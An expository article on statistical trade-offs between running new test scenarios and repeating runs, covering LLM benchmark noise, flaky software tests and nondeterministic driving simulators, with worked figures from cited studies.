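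A rough guess at ρ is often good enough. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong analyse a survey of household spending in Laos that began in 2002 in *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*. Adding a rural village cost about $149 and adding a household $24. Interviewers had to walk for several days to reach some villages, but the cost ratio was only about six because they stayed for a month to help households keep a diary. The survey team chose 15 households per village, mainly for practical reasons. If ρ is 0.05, the best number of households per village is 11, and the team's design is 98% efficient. If ρ is 0.25, the best number is 4, and the efficiency drops to 70%.

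Pettersson and Sisouphanthong also warn that each survey question has its own ρ, so there may be no single best number. A tester who records both crashes and slow responses has the same problem, because crashes may occur in the same few scenarios every time (high ρ) while slow responses turn up almost anywhere (low ρ).

She can estimate the two variances from a small pilot in which she runs each scenario twice. Two runs of a scenario have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of pairs that differ estimates the within-scenario variance. In the running example, about 12 of 100 pairs will differ, which gives 0.06. Subtracting that from μ(1 − μ) leaves 0.03 for the between-scenario variance.

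### Repeats on a fixed number of questions

Miller set out the two-part formula for language models in 2024. He treats the questions in a test as random draws from an imaginary, infinite "super-population" of similar questions, because people usually care more about the underlying skill than about the particular questions. He advises collecting K answers to each question, with K large enough that the within-question variance divided by K is much smaller than the between-question variance.

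In his worked example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between variance is then 1/12 and the within variance is 1/6, the same ratio as in the running example. Answering every question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and answering four times reduces it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many times each question is answered.

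These reductions hold when the number of questions stays the same, so answering each question twice doubles the number of runs. If the number of runs is fixed, answering each question twice means asking half as many questions, and the variance rises by a third. Miller's advice therefore suits someone who has a finished set of questions and spare computing power. He calls adding questions the simplest way to reduce the variance.

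He also advises against lowering the model's temperature to make its answers steadier. In an example with true/false questions, temperature zero raises every chance of success above one half to one and lowers every chance below one half to zero. This eliminates the within variance but triples the between variance from 1/12 to 1/4. An estimate from one answer per question is exactly as noisy as before, and repeated runs can no longer reduce the noise.

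How much repeats help depends on ρ. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model succeeded every time or failed every time on about 80% of the problems. The median ρ was 0.74. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model whose results varied most, compared with 42% in the running example.

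Zhou and colleagues also calculate when repeats would be worthwhile on this benchmark. The best number of runs per problem, k, passes 1 when preparing a problem uses as much of the budget as about 3.5 runs, and reaches 5 at about 88 runs. Since k has to be a whole number, giving every problem a second run is only worthwhile once preparation uses as much as about seven runs. The study used a temperature of 0.3. Higher temperatures usually make answers vary more, which would make repeats more useful.

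Repeats also become more valuable when comparing two models on the same questions. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes much of the variance between questions. The randomness of the answers remains, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that it usually exceeds the remaining variation between questions. On the 164 programming questions of HumanEval, two typical models have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be told apart using separate error bars. Comparing them question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

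For two models trained from the same starting point, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of that from the answers, so the variance from the answers was about 36 times as large. The best-k formula then gives k = 6√s, compared with 1.4√s in the running example. A run here is one answer from each model, so if preparing a question uses as much of the budget as ten runs, each question should get about 19 runs.

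### When the benchmark is the whole population

Sometimes the tasks in a test are the only ones that matter. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions have been published, and a contract that lists every scenario a product must handle is similar. The target is then the average failure probability of those N tasks. Survey statistics covers this case with a correction for the share of the population already sampled:

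variance = (1 − n/N) × between/n + within/(nk).

Once the tester has run every task, n equals N and the between term vanishes, because the sample leaves out no tasks. Any remaining error in her estimate comes from the chance outcomes of the runs, and only repeats can reduce it.

Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios from the running example ten times each. The standard error of her estimate is 0.019 for the large pool and √(0.06/1,000), or about 0.0077, for those 100 scenarios alone. Another ten rounds would reduce the standard error for the 100 scenarios to 0.0055, but the one for the pool only to 0.0182. If she treated the original 1,000 runs as independent draws, she would calculate 0.0095, which is too small for the pool and too large for the 100 scenarios. Zhou and colleagues found errors of about a factor of two in both directions when they treated their own data this way.

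When preparation is free, repeats are still a poor choice until every task has been run. If preparation uses part of the budget, the best-k formula still holds, because the correction subtracts the same amount, between/N, from the variance for every split. The tester can follow the formula until her budget covers all N tasks, then use the rest for repeats.

After every task has been covered, the tester can get a more precise estimate by repeating some tasks more than others. A task with p = 0.5 adds far more chance error than one with p = 0.01. The most precise split, called Neyman allocation, gives each task runs in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), so the task with p = 0.5 gets about five times as many. If the tester knew every p in advance, this split would roughly halve the variance in the running example.

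The tester doesn't know the tasks' failure probabilities, and learning them uses up runs. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) first run every task equally often in a short pilot, then divide the remaining runs according to the results. They combine the estimates from the two stages using weights fixed in advance, because pooling each task's runs could bias the average. In replays of recorded answers from six models, the method reduced the variance by 12.8% on average with eight runs per task and by 33.6% with 64. Knowing the failure probabilities exactly would have reduced it by about 60%.

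*JustRUA* (2026), a study of language-model agents that operate robots, uses a simpler version of the idea. Of its 42 tasks, the 23 whose scores had varied most in earlier rounds run on four layouts each, and the other 19 run on one. These 111 episodes gave a steadier overall score than running every task three times, which takes 126 episodes. The layouts differ in difficulty, so the extra episodes are not pure repeats.

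### A good estimate of unknown accuracy

A tester who wants to estimate the average failure rate over a large pool of scenarios can calculate the estimate's standard error from single runs. If she runs 1,000 scenarios once each and 100 of the runs fail, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or 0.0095. She doesn't need to know how much of the variance is between scenarios and how much is within them.

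For a fixed set of tasks, she does need to know whether the same tasks fail every time. Suppose the 1,000 tasks are the whole benchmark and 100 of them fail in one round. Those 100 may always fail and the others never, in which case the failure rate is exactly 10%. Or every task may fail one time in ten, in which case another round could easily give 9% or 11%. She can't tell which is true from a single round.

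In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) address this problem by using a small part of the budget for repeats. They used recorded results from five runs of each of 880 tasks in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks. The goal was to estimate the average of all 4,400 results by looking at only 1,100. Their method samples one randomly chosen run of every task and a second run of 220 randomly chosen tasks, with all choices made before any outcome is seen. It then averages the results within each task and averages those values over tasks.

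The 220 pairs show how often two runs of the same task disagree. If disagreements are rare, the unobserved runs probably match the observed ones and can't change the average much. For example, if none of the 220 pairs disagree, the evaluator can be 97.5% confident that the underlying disagreement rate is below 1.7%.

With single runs alone, a standard bound gives a 95% interval of ±4.6 percentage points around the estimate. With 220 repeats, the simpler of the paper's two main intervals narrows this to ±1.0 point if no pairs disagree, ±2.2 if 11 disagree, and ±2.7 if 22 disagree. Drawing 1,100 of the 4,400 results completely at random gives about ±2.6 points when the average score is near one half, so the repeats are worth having only if most pairs agree.

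Cheng and colleagues also prove how fast the interval can shrink as the benchmark grows. Let M be the number of tasks and t the number of extra runs. They consider benchmarks on which all planned runs of a task agree, but require the interval to remain valid on benchmarks where runs disagree. If the evaluator must cover every task, the best achievable width in the worst case is proportional to 1/√(M(t + 1)). Quadrupling the number of tasks therefore halves the width if there are no repeats, and cuts it to a quarter if a fixed share of the tasks gets a second run.

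If the evaluator may skip tasks, the best rate is 1/√(M(t + √M)). Even with a budget of only M runs, she can skip about √M tasks and use the saved runs to repeat others. No strategy can beat either rate by more than a constant factor, even if it chooses each run based on earlier results. But a constant factor can matter a great deal on a real benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, the version that skipped 29 tasks gave intervals about 30% wider than random sampling.

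The version that covered every task usually gave a narrower interval. For each of 16 model configurations, the researchers repeated the random selection 1,000 times and compared their more refined interval with one from 1,100 results drawn at random from all 4,400. Their interval was narrower on average in 15 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The largest reduction was 47%, and in the other configuration their interval was 5% wider.

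Part of the improvement comes from covering every task. A random draw of 1,100 results misses about 210 of the 880 tasks and observes others several times. Running every task once, with no repeats, reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by a median of 89% compared with the same number of random draws, but the interval around the estimate was 56% wider than the random-sampling interval. Fifteen repeats were enough to make it slightly narrower, and going beyond 440 repeats brought no further gain.

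The guarantee applies only to the five recorded runs of those 880 tasks. Covering new runs of the same tasks requires widening the interval by about two percentage points on each side, which can cancel most of the gain. The interval does not apply to new tasks. The replays also used results from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which a median of 89% of tasks had the same outcome in all five runs. An evaluator can't know beforehand whether another model will be as consistent.

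The gains also depend on benchmark size. In constructed examples where every task's runs agreed and about 10% of tasks were repeated, the interval with 128 tasks was 31% wider than the one from random sampling, but with 512 tasks it was 34% narrower. In records of language-model agents, where one planned run could include up to two attempts at a task, the refined interval was narrower in only 6 of 144 comparisons.

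## What rerunning finds in ordinary software tests

A software project usually has a fixed collection of tests, called its test suite. The developers have already prepared these scenarios, so a tester who wants to know which tests are flaky has little choice but to rerun the suite. She runs it many times without changing the code and looks for tests that have both passed and failed. A test that gives the same result every time may still be flaky, so she has to decide how many times to run the suite.

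### Ten thousand runs of the same suites

In one of the largest rerun studies, *FlakeFlagger* (2021), Alshammari, Morris and colleagues ran the complete test suites of 24 Java projects 10,000 times each and rebooted the machine after every run. This used more than five years of computing time and exposed 811 flaky tests among 22,245.

They also estimated how many of the 811 tests a smaller budget would have found, assuming each test fails independently from run to run. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tests. Its last column gives the corresponding shares for the running example, counting only scenarios that fail at least once in 10,000 runs.

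| Runs of each suite | Flaky tests found (estimate) | Share of all 811 | New flaky tests per additional run of all 24 suites | Share in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 211 | 26% | 21 | 41% |
| 100 | 365 | 45% | 1.7 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 543 | 67% | 0.2 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 811 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |

More than half of the flaky tests would probably have gone undetected after 100 runs, and a third after 1,000. The projects differed so much that no single number of reruns suits them all. In Spring Boot, ten runs would have found 71% of the 163 flaky tests. In Alluxio, ten runs would have found none of the 116 flaky tests, but 100 runs would have found 91%. In OkHttp, 1,000 runs would have found only 15 of the 100 flaky tests.

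Even ten thousand runs did not find every known flaky test. Two earlier studies by other researchers had reported 20 and 70 flaky tests in the same code, but the reruns found only 10 of the first group and 28 of the second. For the second group, Alshammari and colleagues checked the old logs and confirmed that the tests they had missed were flaky.

In *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns*, Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020) ran the test suites of 26 modules from 23 Java projects 4,000 times each and found 107 flaky tests. Failure rates were similarly low, with half of these tests failing in fewer than 0.5% of runs. A test that fails in exactly 0.5% of runs has a 5% chance of failing at least once in ten runs, 39% in 100 and 99% in 1,000.

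All these percentages assume independent runs, and some of the tests the researchers inspected by hand break that assumption. Three tests in one project shared 152 network ports and left a file marking each port they used, which nothing deleted. On a fresh machine, each test passed about 50 times before the ports ran out, then failed on every run. Ten runs on each of 400 fresh machines would never have shown the problem.

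Four other tests generated random data from the clock and failed only if they ran during a certain 95 seconds of each hour, or 2.6% of the time. A tester who runs such a test ten times within one minute has about a 4% chance of seeing a failure, compared with about 24% if she runs it at ten random times of day.

### When a failure depends on the order

Repeating a suite in the same order can't expose tests whose result depends only on which tests ran before them. One such test, in the Java project Elastic-Job, checks that a component has been shut down. It passes on its own but fails if it runs directly after tests that start the component and leave it running.

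Lam, Oei and colleagues (2019), in *iDFlakies*, searched 683 Java projects with a tool that shuffles tests between runs. They found 422 flaky tests in 82 projects and classified 213 of them as purely order-dependent. On 183 of the projects they also compared several ways of ordering the tests:

| Order of the tests | Runs of a suite | Order-dependent tests found | Other flaky tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
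| Original order every time | 11,968 | 0 | 40 |
| Random order of classes, and of tests within each class | 31,181 | 162 | 74 |
| Reversed order, usually run once | far fewer | 47 | 9 |

The random orders had 2.6 times as many runs as the original order, which may explain why they found more of the other flaky tests. Among modules with flaky tests, 2.7% of runs in the original order contained a failure, compared with 50% of runs in the fully reversed order. A tester who has room for one extra run should therefore run the suite in reverse order.

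Shuffling uses hardly any extra budget if developers already run the suite after every code change, because each run can use a new order. Only 8 of the 683 projects had turned on their build tool's option to run classes in random order.

The order in which tests run also affects tests that are random for other reasons. In the 4,000-run study, 70 of the 98 tests run in at least three orders failed at significantly different rates depending on the order. One test, which had to start a server within a time limit, failed in 39% of runs when run alone but in 0% to 20% of runs in the full suite, depending on the order, because earlier tests could trigger Java's compiler and make the server start faster. Lam and colleagues advise running more orders with fewer runs of each. Each order acts as a scenario, so this is again an argument for new scenarios over repeats.

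### Covering every pair of tests

Running a suite forwards and then backwards puts each test before every other test in one of the two runs. This can still miss order-dependent tests, because a third test that runs between two others may undo the change that would have caused the failure. A stricter method runs each test immediately after every other test at least once.

With N tests there are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, and each order of the suite covers N − 1 of them as neighbours. The tester therefore needs at least N orders. For four tests A, B, C and D, these four orders are enough:

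- A B D C
- B C A D
- C D B A
- D A C B

Each line shifts every letter in the line above one place along the alphabet, with A following D. All 12 ordered pairs of consecutive tests appear exactly once. This arrangement is called a Tuscan square, and one exists for every number of tests except three and five. Wei, Yi and colleagues, in *Probabilistic and Systematic Coverage of Consecutive Test-Method Pairs* (2021), used Tuscan squares to look for order-dependent tests.

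In a random order of N tests, the probability that a given test directly follows another given test is 1/N. With 100 tests, there are 9,900 ordered pairs. A tester needs 299 random orders for a 95% chance of covering one particular pair, and about 915 for the expected number of missing pairs to fall below one. A Tuscan square covers all 9,900 pairs in 100 orders.

The method can miss a failure that occurs only after two particular tests have run, or one that also depends on timing. Java test frameworks normally keep the tests of a class together, which rules out some pairs and makes others harder to cover. A tester who can't run all the orders can start with the most likely candidates. *Reduction of Test Re runs by Prioritizing Potential Order Dependent Flaky Tests* (2025) proposes finding them by looking at static fields that test classes share, which are variables that keep their values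 from one test to the next.

### Failures that need a different machine

Reruns on one machine also keep its settings and software the same. Some Java collections have no guaranteed order but often return their items in the same order every time. A test that relies on that order can pass for years and then fail after an upgrade. The tool NonDex varies the order in ways that Java's documentation allows. *Evaluating NonDex for Modern Java Ecosystem* (2025) reports 1,590 flaky tests in 36 projects that use the build tool Maven and 1,384 in 35 projects that use Gradle, another build tool.

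*Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that machine settings had a large effect on tests of web services. A REST API lets other programs send requests to a web service. The researchers used EvoMaster, a fuzzer that sends requests to a service and turns the responses into tests with expected results. They generated tests for 36 APIs, with and without access to the source code, and ran every test 100 times on each of two computers.

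Tests failed in 31 of the APIs, and the paper counts these APIs as flaky. In 11 of them, essentially every failing test failed in all 100 runs on a given machine, because the response had changed after the fuzzer recorded it and then stayed the same. Only 20 APIs had tests that both passed and failed during the reruns.

Of the tests generated for the service proxyprint with access to its source code, 2.9% failed on the first machine and 45.4% failed on the second. In proxyprint and one other service, 1,081 tests expected an error message worded according to the first machine's language setting. A single run on a machine with a different language setting reveals this problem, which a hundred more runs on the first machine would not reveal.

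Zhang and colleagues also built a tool, FlakyCatch, that reruns each generated test once and disables any check whose value has changed. Since a timestamp or identifier may be the same in both runs, the tool also looks for text that resembles one. For tests generated with access to the source code, the failure rate fell in 18 of the 31 affected APIs, and the reduction was statistically significant in eight. The tool reruns tests on the same machine, so it can't detect differences between machines. A disabled check also can't catch a real fault that later appears in that part of the response.

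### Adding load to the machine

A tester can also try to make each run more likely to fail. Raising a test's failure probability from 0.5% to 5% cuts the runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure from 598 to 59.

Many flaky tests fail when one operation takes longer than expected, so keeping the machine busy can expose them. *Shake It!* (Silva, Teixeira and d'Amorim, 2020) describes Shaker, a tool that runs other programs alongside the tests to compete for processor time and memory. In experiments on 11 Android apps, Shaker found 95% of the flaky tests, compared with 37.5% for ordinary reruns. It also exposed 61 flaky tests that 50 ordinary reruns had missed.

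Load doesn't make every test more likely to fail. In user-interface tests from 20 macOS projects, failing runs of flaky tests spent less time at the processor limit than passing runs. Runs under load may also take longer and use more of the budget. Since load changes p, a tester can't use the results to estimate how often a test fails under normal conditions.

### Controlling which thread runs next

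Load disturbs the timing of threads without controlling it. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) introduced probabilistic concurrency testing, in which the scheduler selects which thread runs at each step.

Their guarantee depends on the depth of a bug, d, the smallest number of conditions on the order of steps needed to guarantee that it triggers. Suppose thread A checks that a file is open and then reads it, while thread B closes the file. The program fails if B closes the file after A's check and before A's read, which are two conditions, so d = 2.

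For a program with t threads and at most m steps in total, each run works as follows:

1. The scheduler gives the t threads the priorities d, d + 1, …, d + t − 1 in random order.
2. It picks d − 1 random step numbers between 1 and m, called change points, and numbers them from 1 to d − 1.
3. It always runs the thread with the highest priority among those that can proceed.
4. When execution reaches change point i, it lowers the priority of the running thread to i, which is below every starting priority.

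In the file example, the threads start with priorities 2 and 3, and there is one change point. Thread A gets the higher priority with probability 1/2 and starts first. With probability at least 1/m, the change point falls on A's read, and A drops to priority 1 just before reading. Thread B then runs and closes the file. When A continues, it tries to read the closed file and fails. The chance of this sequence is at least 1/(2m).

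The same reasoning for any number of threads and any depth gives

chance of exposing the bug in one run ≥ 1 / (t × m^(d−1)).

With four threads and 1,000 steps, a bug of depth 2 appears in each run with probability at least 1/4,000, so about 12,000 runs are enough for a 95% chance of finding it. For the same chance, a bug of depth 1 needs at most 11 runs, and a bug of depth 3 needs at most about 12 million. These are worst cases, and in experiments the scheduler often did better than its guarantee.

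Ordinary reruns have no such minimum, because the operating system may keep running the steps in nearly the same order. The guarantee holds for one test with one set of inputs, and only if each run uses fresh random choices. It doesn't cover failures with other causes, such as a network outage.

### What companies rerun

Large companies run their tests so often that rerunning everything would take a great deal of computing time. Google reruns only tests that have just failed, up to ten times each. If 100 of 10,000 tests fail, this takes at most 1,000 extra runs, whereas rerunning the whole suite ten times would take 100,000. This approach misses flaky tests that happen to pass, but they may fail the next time the suite runs. Even so, SAP uses 500 hours of computing a day to rerun flaky failures in one stage of testing its HANA database.

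Five reruns might do nearly as well as ten. Lam and colleagues recorded the longest unbroken series of failures for each of their 107 flaky tests. For 87.8% of the tests, that series was no longer than five failures, so five reruns after a first failure would have produced a pass. Seven reruns would have raised this share only to about 91%, and the remaining tests needed many more than ten.

How much these reruns appear to help depends partly on whether a company counts all failures or only changes from pass to fail. Alshammari and colleagues cite reports that flaky tests cause 4.56% of test failures at Google and about 5% in two product groups at Microsoft. But John Micco of Google reports in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (2016) that about 84% of changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. A broken test can fail in every run until someone repairs it, which adds many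 failures to the total but only one change from pass to fail. A developer whose test has just started failing therefore has good reason to suspect flakiness.

The same suspicion can lead people to dismiss real faults. Suppose a code change introduces a timing error that makes a test fail half the time. After the first failure, a rule that accepts any pass in ten reruns as proof of flakiness will dismiss the failure unless all ten reruns fail too, and the chance of that is about one in 1,000. Micco describes another option at Google, under which a test is marked as flaky and a failure is reported only if the test fails three times in a row. This would report the timing error in one case out of eight. He acknowledges that this option encourages developers to ignore flakiness in their own tests.

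Luo and colleagues found that about a quarter of the flaky-test repairs in their study changed the program itself, and nearly all of those corrected a real bug. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) examined records from the web browser Chromium and found that flaky tests had revealed more than a third of the faults introduced by code changes. When methods for predicting flaky tests flagged a test, they were right 99.2% of the time, but relying on them would have missed about 76% of those faults. A flaky test can fail because of a new fault, so knowing that a test is flaky doesn't explain its latest failure.

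Predictions are safer as a guide to which tests to rerun. Alshammari and colleagues built FlakeFlagger partly for this purpose. The tool uses features such as a test's running time and the code it covers. It wrongly flagged 380 tests as flaky, compared with 4,674 for an earlier method.

*Probabilistic flakiness* (Machalica, Chmiel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Meta scores each test's flakiness instead of labelling the test flaky or reliable. The score estimates the chance that a test fails on a version of the code on which it could have passed. A single failure can't show whether the code or the test caused it, but a pass on a retry shows that the test could pass on that version. A statistical model combines many such records for each test. Meta already retries failing tests, so the score needs few additional runs, and developers can use it to see when a test becomes less reliable.

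But the score uses only passes and failures, so an intermittent fault in the product raises it just as a badly written test does. Someone still has to find out why the test fails.

### A few long runs or many short ones

When a program generates random tests, the tester also has to choose how long each run should be. A run might be a series of random operations on a file system, starting from an empty disk. With a budget of B operations and runs of length L, she gets B/L runs. If P(L) is the chance that a run of length L fails, the expected number of failing runs is

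(B/L) × P(L).

Doubling the length is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the chance of failure. Repeating a scenario independently can never do this, as the limit of kp shows, but a longer run can, because its operations build on one another. Andrews, Groce and colleagues, in *Random Test Run Length and Effectiveness* (2008), illustrate this with ten buffers, areas of memory that hold data. Each operation writes one or two items to a random buffer, and one faulty buffer overflows when it receives its tenth item. A run of four operations can't fail at all. Calculating the chances for longer runs gives:

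| Operations per run (L) | Chance that a run fails | Failing runs per million operations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6% | about 300 |
| 50 | 26% | about 5,200 |
| 92 | 82% | about 9,000 |
| 200 | almost 100% | about 5,000 |

The best run length is 92 operations. Most longer runs fail before they end, which wastes their remaining operations. If the tester stops each run at its first failure and uses the remaining operations for new runs, very long runs no longer do worse.

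Long runs aren't best for every real program. The researchers used about 25 billion operations to test successive versions of a file system for space missions at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Short runs were best for the earliest version, probably because one fault could appear only just after start-up. Runs of 1,000 operations, the team's usual length, found less than a hundredth as many failures in that version as runs of the best length. For several later versions, 1,000 operations was close to the best length.

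Long runs also make failures harder to understand, since most operations before a failure have nothing to do with it. A program can remove the irrelevant ones by rerunning shortened copies of the run, but for one version of the file system this took almost one and a half times as many operations as the testing. Andrews and colleagues suggest starting with short runs and lengthening them until the failure rate drops, at least for programs that fail fairly often. They warn that this search may use more of the budget than a better run length saves.

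## Repeated runs in driving simulators

Each step of a simulated drive also depends on the steps before it, so a small difference near the start can change the result. Each run can take several minutes, so most testing budgets are too small for thousands of repeats.

The tester specifies the road layout, the weather, the car's route and the behaviour of other road users. The simulator builds this world and places the car under test in it. In each time step, often a twentieth of a second, the simulator calculates what the car's cameras and other sensors would register. The driving system returns steering, throttle and brake commands, and the simulator moves the vehicles accordingly. The run ends when the car reaches its destination or runs out of time. The test oracle counts violations, such as collisions or red lights the car ran, and usually passes the run only if there were none.

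Some simulators also vary the behaviour of other drivers on purpose. Setting a random seed can make this variation repeatable, but not the variation caused by the simulator's timing.

### How small differences grow

Chance and colleagues left out the driving system to see how much CARLA varies by itself. They gave cars and pedestrians fixed routes through a T-junction and repeated each of six tests 1,000 times. When only pedestrians moved, their positions varied by less than a trillionth of a metre. Two cars that didn't collide strayed up to 3 cm from their average paths, and two that collided strayed up to 31 cm. The largest deviation, 59 cm, came from a test in which a car hit a pedestrian. A second car that wasn't involved in the collision also began to deviate about five seconds later.

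Deviations stayed below 1 cm when the researchers ignored everything after a collision and kept the load on the machine to about 75% or less. Running several simulations at once to fit more tests into a fixed budget may therefore make each one less repeatable.

Large deviations can also be rare. In earlier tests by the same group, 997 of 1,000 repeats agreed almost exactly, while three were off by more than about 10 cm. If such deviations occur in 0.3% of runs, a tester who does 100 repeats has a 74% chance of seeing none.

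Adding a driving system creates feedback. A slightly different camera image leads to a slightly different steering command, which changes the car's position and therefore the next image. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2026), in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how quickly runs of the same scenario diverge. In CARLA, they tested TransFuser++, a neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, they tested a small neural network that comes with the simulator.

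They compared two runs step by step, scored the similarity of each pair of sensor readings and each pair of commands from 0 to 1, and multiplied the scores. In CARLA, the average product fell below 0.1 after 12 simulated seconds. In MetaDrive, it was still 0.954 after two minutes. The CARLA runs were more similar than their average product suggests, because a product of many scores falls quickly. Twelve seconds contain 240 steps, which give 480 scores, so an average score of 0.995 is enough to bring the product down to about 0.1.

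In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs differed within the first three sets of sensor readings. So most of the variation begins while the simulator is setting up the scene, and controlling that stage better could make many more runs repeatable.

### Ten runs of each scenario

Runs that follow different paths can still get the same verdict. A car that runs a red light fails the test whether it crosses the junction slightly to the left or to the right. Osikowicz and colleagues therefore also ran each scenario ten times and compared the violations. In CARLA, 96 of the 220 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky by their definition, and 46 of those produced three or more distinct behaviours. In MetaDrive, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The two simulators ran different driving systems on different scenarios, so the gap can't be attributed to the simulators alone.

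They call a scenario flaky if the number of violations of any requirement differs between runs. A scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others is therefore flaky, even though it fails every time. In one of the most variable CARLA scenarios, another car cuts in on a motorway. Two runs of it both break the rule against collisions but end differently. In one, the other car pulls ahead first, and the severe collision that follows stops the car under test. In the other, the cars collide at a lower relative speed and the car under test completes its route.

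At most 96 scenarios therefore had both a pass and a failure in the ten runs. For comparison, ten runs would produce both in 34% of scenarios in the running example.

Most of the variation in CARLA came from two requirements: avoiding collisions with other vehicles and not driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic. The number of red lights and stop signs the car ran hardly varied. Osikowicz and colleagues note that this version of CARLA has a known problem detecting collisions, so some of the variation may come from the test oracle rather than the driving.

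They advise testers to check for flakiness before an experiment with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each, which takes at least 25 hours at five minutes per run. Thirty scenarios are plenty if flakiness is as common as in CARLA. If it is as rare as in MetaDrive, a sample of 30 will include no flaky scenario 91% of the time.

Fewer repeats of more scenarios would find more flaky ones. One run can't show that a scenario is flaky, so the single-run rule for finding failures doesn't apply here. The chance that k runs include both a pass and a failure is

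1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

The chance that repeated runs of a scenario include both a pass and a failure is 2p(1 − p) for two runs and 3p(1 − p) for three, where p is the scenario's failure probability. Both equal p(1 − p) per run, and any larger number of runs gives less. If preparing scenarios uses none of the budget, two or three runs per scenario are best for finding flaky scenarios, whatever their failure probabilities. In the running example, 300 runs would expose about 18 flaky scenarios if the tester ran 150 scenarios twice each, but only ten if she ran 30 scenarios ten times each. More runs per scenario are better for learning how a particular scenario behaves.

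### Five set-ups, from 1% to 74% flaky

Amini, Naseri and Nejati used the stricter definition, a change between pass and fail, in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023; journal version 2024). They tested three driving systems in CARLA: its built-in autopilot; Pylot, which combines several neural networks with a conventional controller; and Transfuser, which uses a single network. They also tested the autopilot of another simulator, BeamNG, both in traffic and on an empty single-lane road taken from a testing competition.

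The experiment ran 1,000 randomly generated scenarios ten times each for every set-up except Transfuser, which had only 100 scenarios because its runs took so long. Based on average run times, the experiment would take about 78 days on a single machine without parallel runs. For each requirement, the table gives the share of scenarios that had both a pass and a failure in their ten runs.

| Set-up | Minutes per run | Staying in lane | Distance from other vehicles | Distance from fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
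|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA autopilot | 1.5 | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| Pylot in CARLA | 5.6 | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Transfuser in CARLA | 12 | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG autopilot in traffic | 2 | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| BeamNG autopilot on an empty road | 1 | 0.9% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The two BeamNG rows use the same simulator and autopilot, so the large difference between them must come from the scenarios and how the researchers scored them. A tester who measures flakiness on simple roads can't assume the result holds in traffic.

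Amini and colleagues also conclude that Pylot's design leads to fewer flaky tests than Transfuser's. Pylot did have a lower rate of flaky tests for staying in lane, but Transfuser's rate was slightly lower for distance from other vehicles, and that rate comes from only 100 scenarios. They also conclude that CARLA is less flaky than BeamNG. However, the two autopilots differed, and the researchers could fix the types of the other vehicles in CARLA but not in BeamNG.

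To check whether flaky results came from the simulation breaking down, two of the researchers watched all ten runs of each of 40 scenarios whose scores had varied noticeably. The simulation violated basic physics in only one scenario, where the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. In 11 others, vehicles became unstable or behaved erratically, for example by spinning around. The remaining 28 contained ordinary differences between runs, such as a car that stopped at a red light and sometimes failed to start again when the light turned green.

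The researchers advise testers to discard only the first kind and investigate the rest. They didn't establish how many of the other 39 involved a real fault in the driving system. They suspect that the spinning and other erratic behaviour came from CARLA's autopilot, so it may not matter to someone testing a different driving system.

### One run against ten runs

Amini and colleagues then asked whether repeated runs help a search find failures. One version of the search ran each random scenario once, and the other ran it ten times and kept the worst result. They ran each version 20 times with 50 scenarios per search, for a total of 1,000 scenarios per version. The single-run version therefore used 1,000 simulations, and the ten-run version used 10,000.

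The first two columns of figures below are the paper's counts of failing scenarios. The last column is calculated by dividing the ten-run count by ten, to allow comparison with the single-run count for the same number of simulations. Neither version found failures for Pylot's other two requirements.

| Set-up and requirement | Ten-run version, 10,000 simulations | Single-run version, 1,000 simulations | Ten-run version, per 1,000 simulations |
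|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA autopilot, lane | 611 | 203 | 61 |
| CARLA autopilot, other vehicles | 645 | 0 | 65 |
| CARLA autopilot, fixed objects | 888 | 122 | 89 |
| CARLA autopilot, destination | 489 | 225 | 49 |
| Pylot, lane | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Pylot, other vehicles | 66 | 19 | 7 |
| BeamNG autopilot, lane | 669 | 240 | 67 |
| BeamNG autopilot, other vehicles | 744 | 712 | 74 |
| BeamNG autopilot, fixed objects | 328 | 325 | 33 |
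| BeamNG autopilot, destination | 227 | 129 | 23 |

The paper concludes that repeating tests finds significantly more failures. But for the same number of simulations, the single-run version does better in eight of the ten rows.

However, the counts themselves are doubtful. If 645 of 1,000 scenarios fail at least once in ten runs, the average failure probability per run must be at least 6.45%, because a scenario is at most ten times as likely to fail in ten runs as in one. A thousand single runs should then produce about 65 failures or more, but the paper reports none. If the runs are independent, chance can't plausibly explain that gap.

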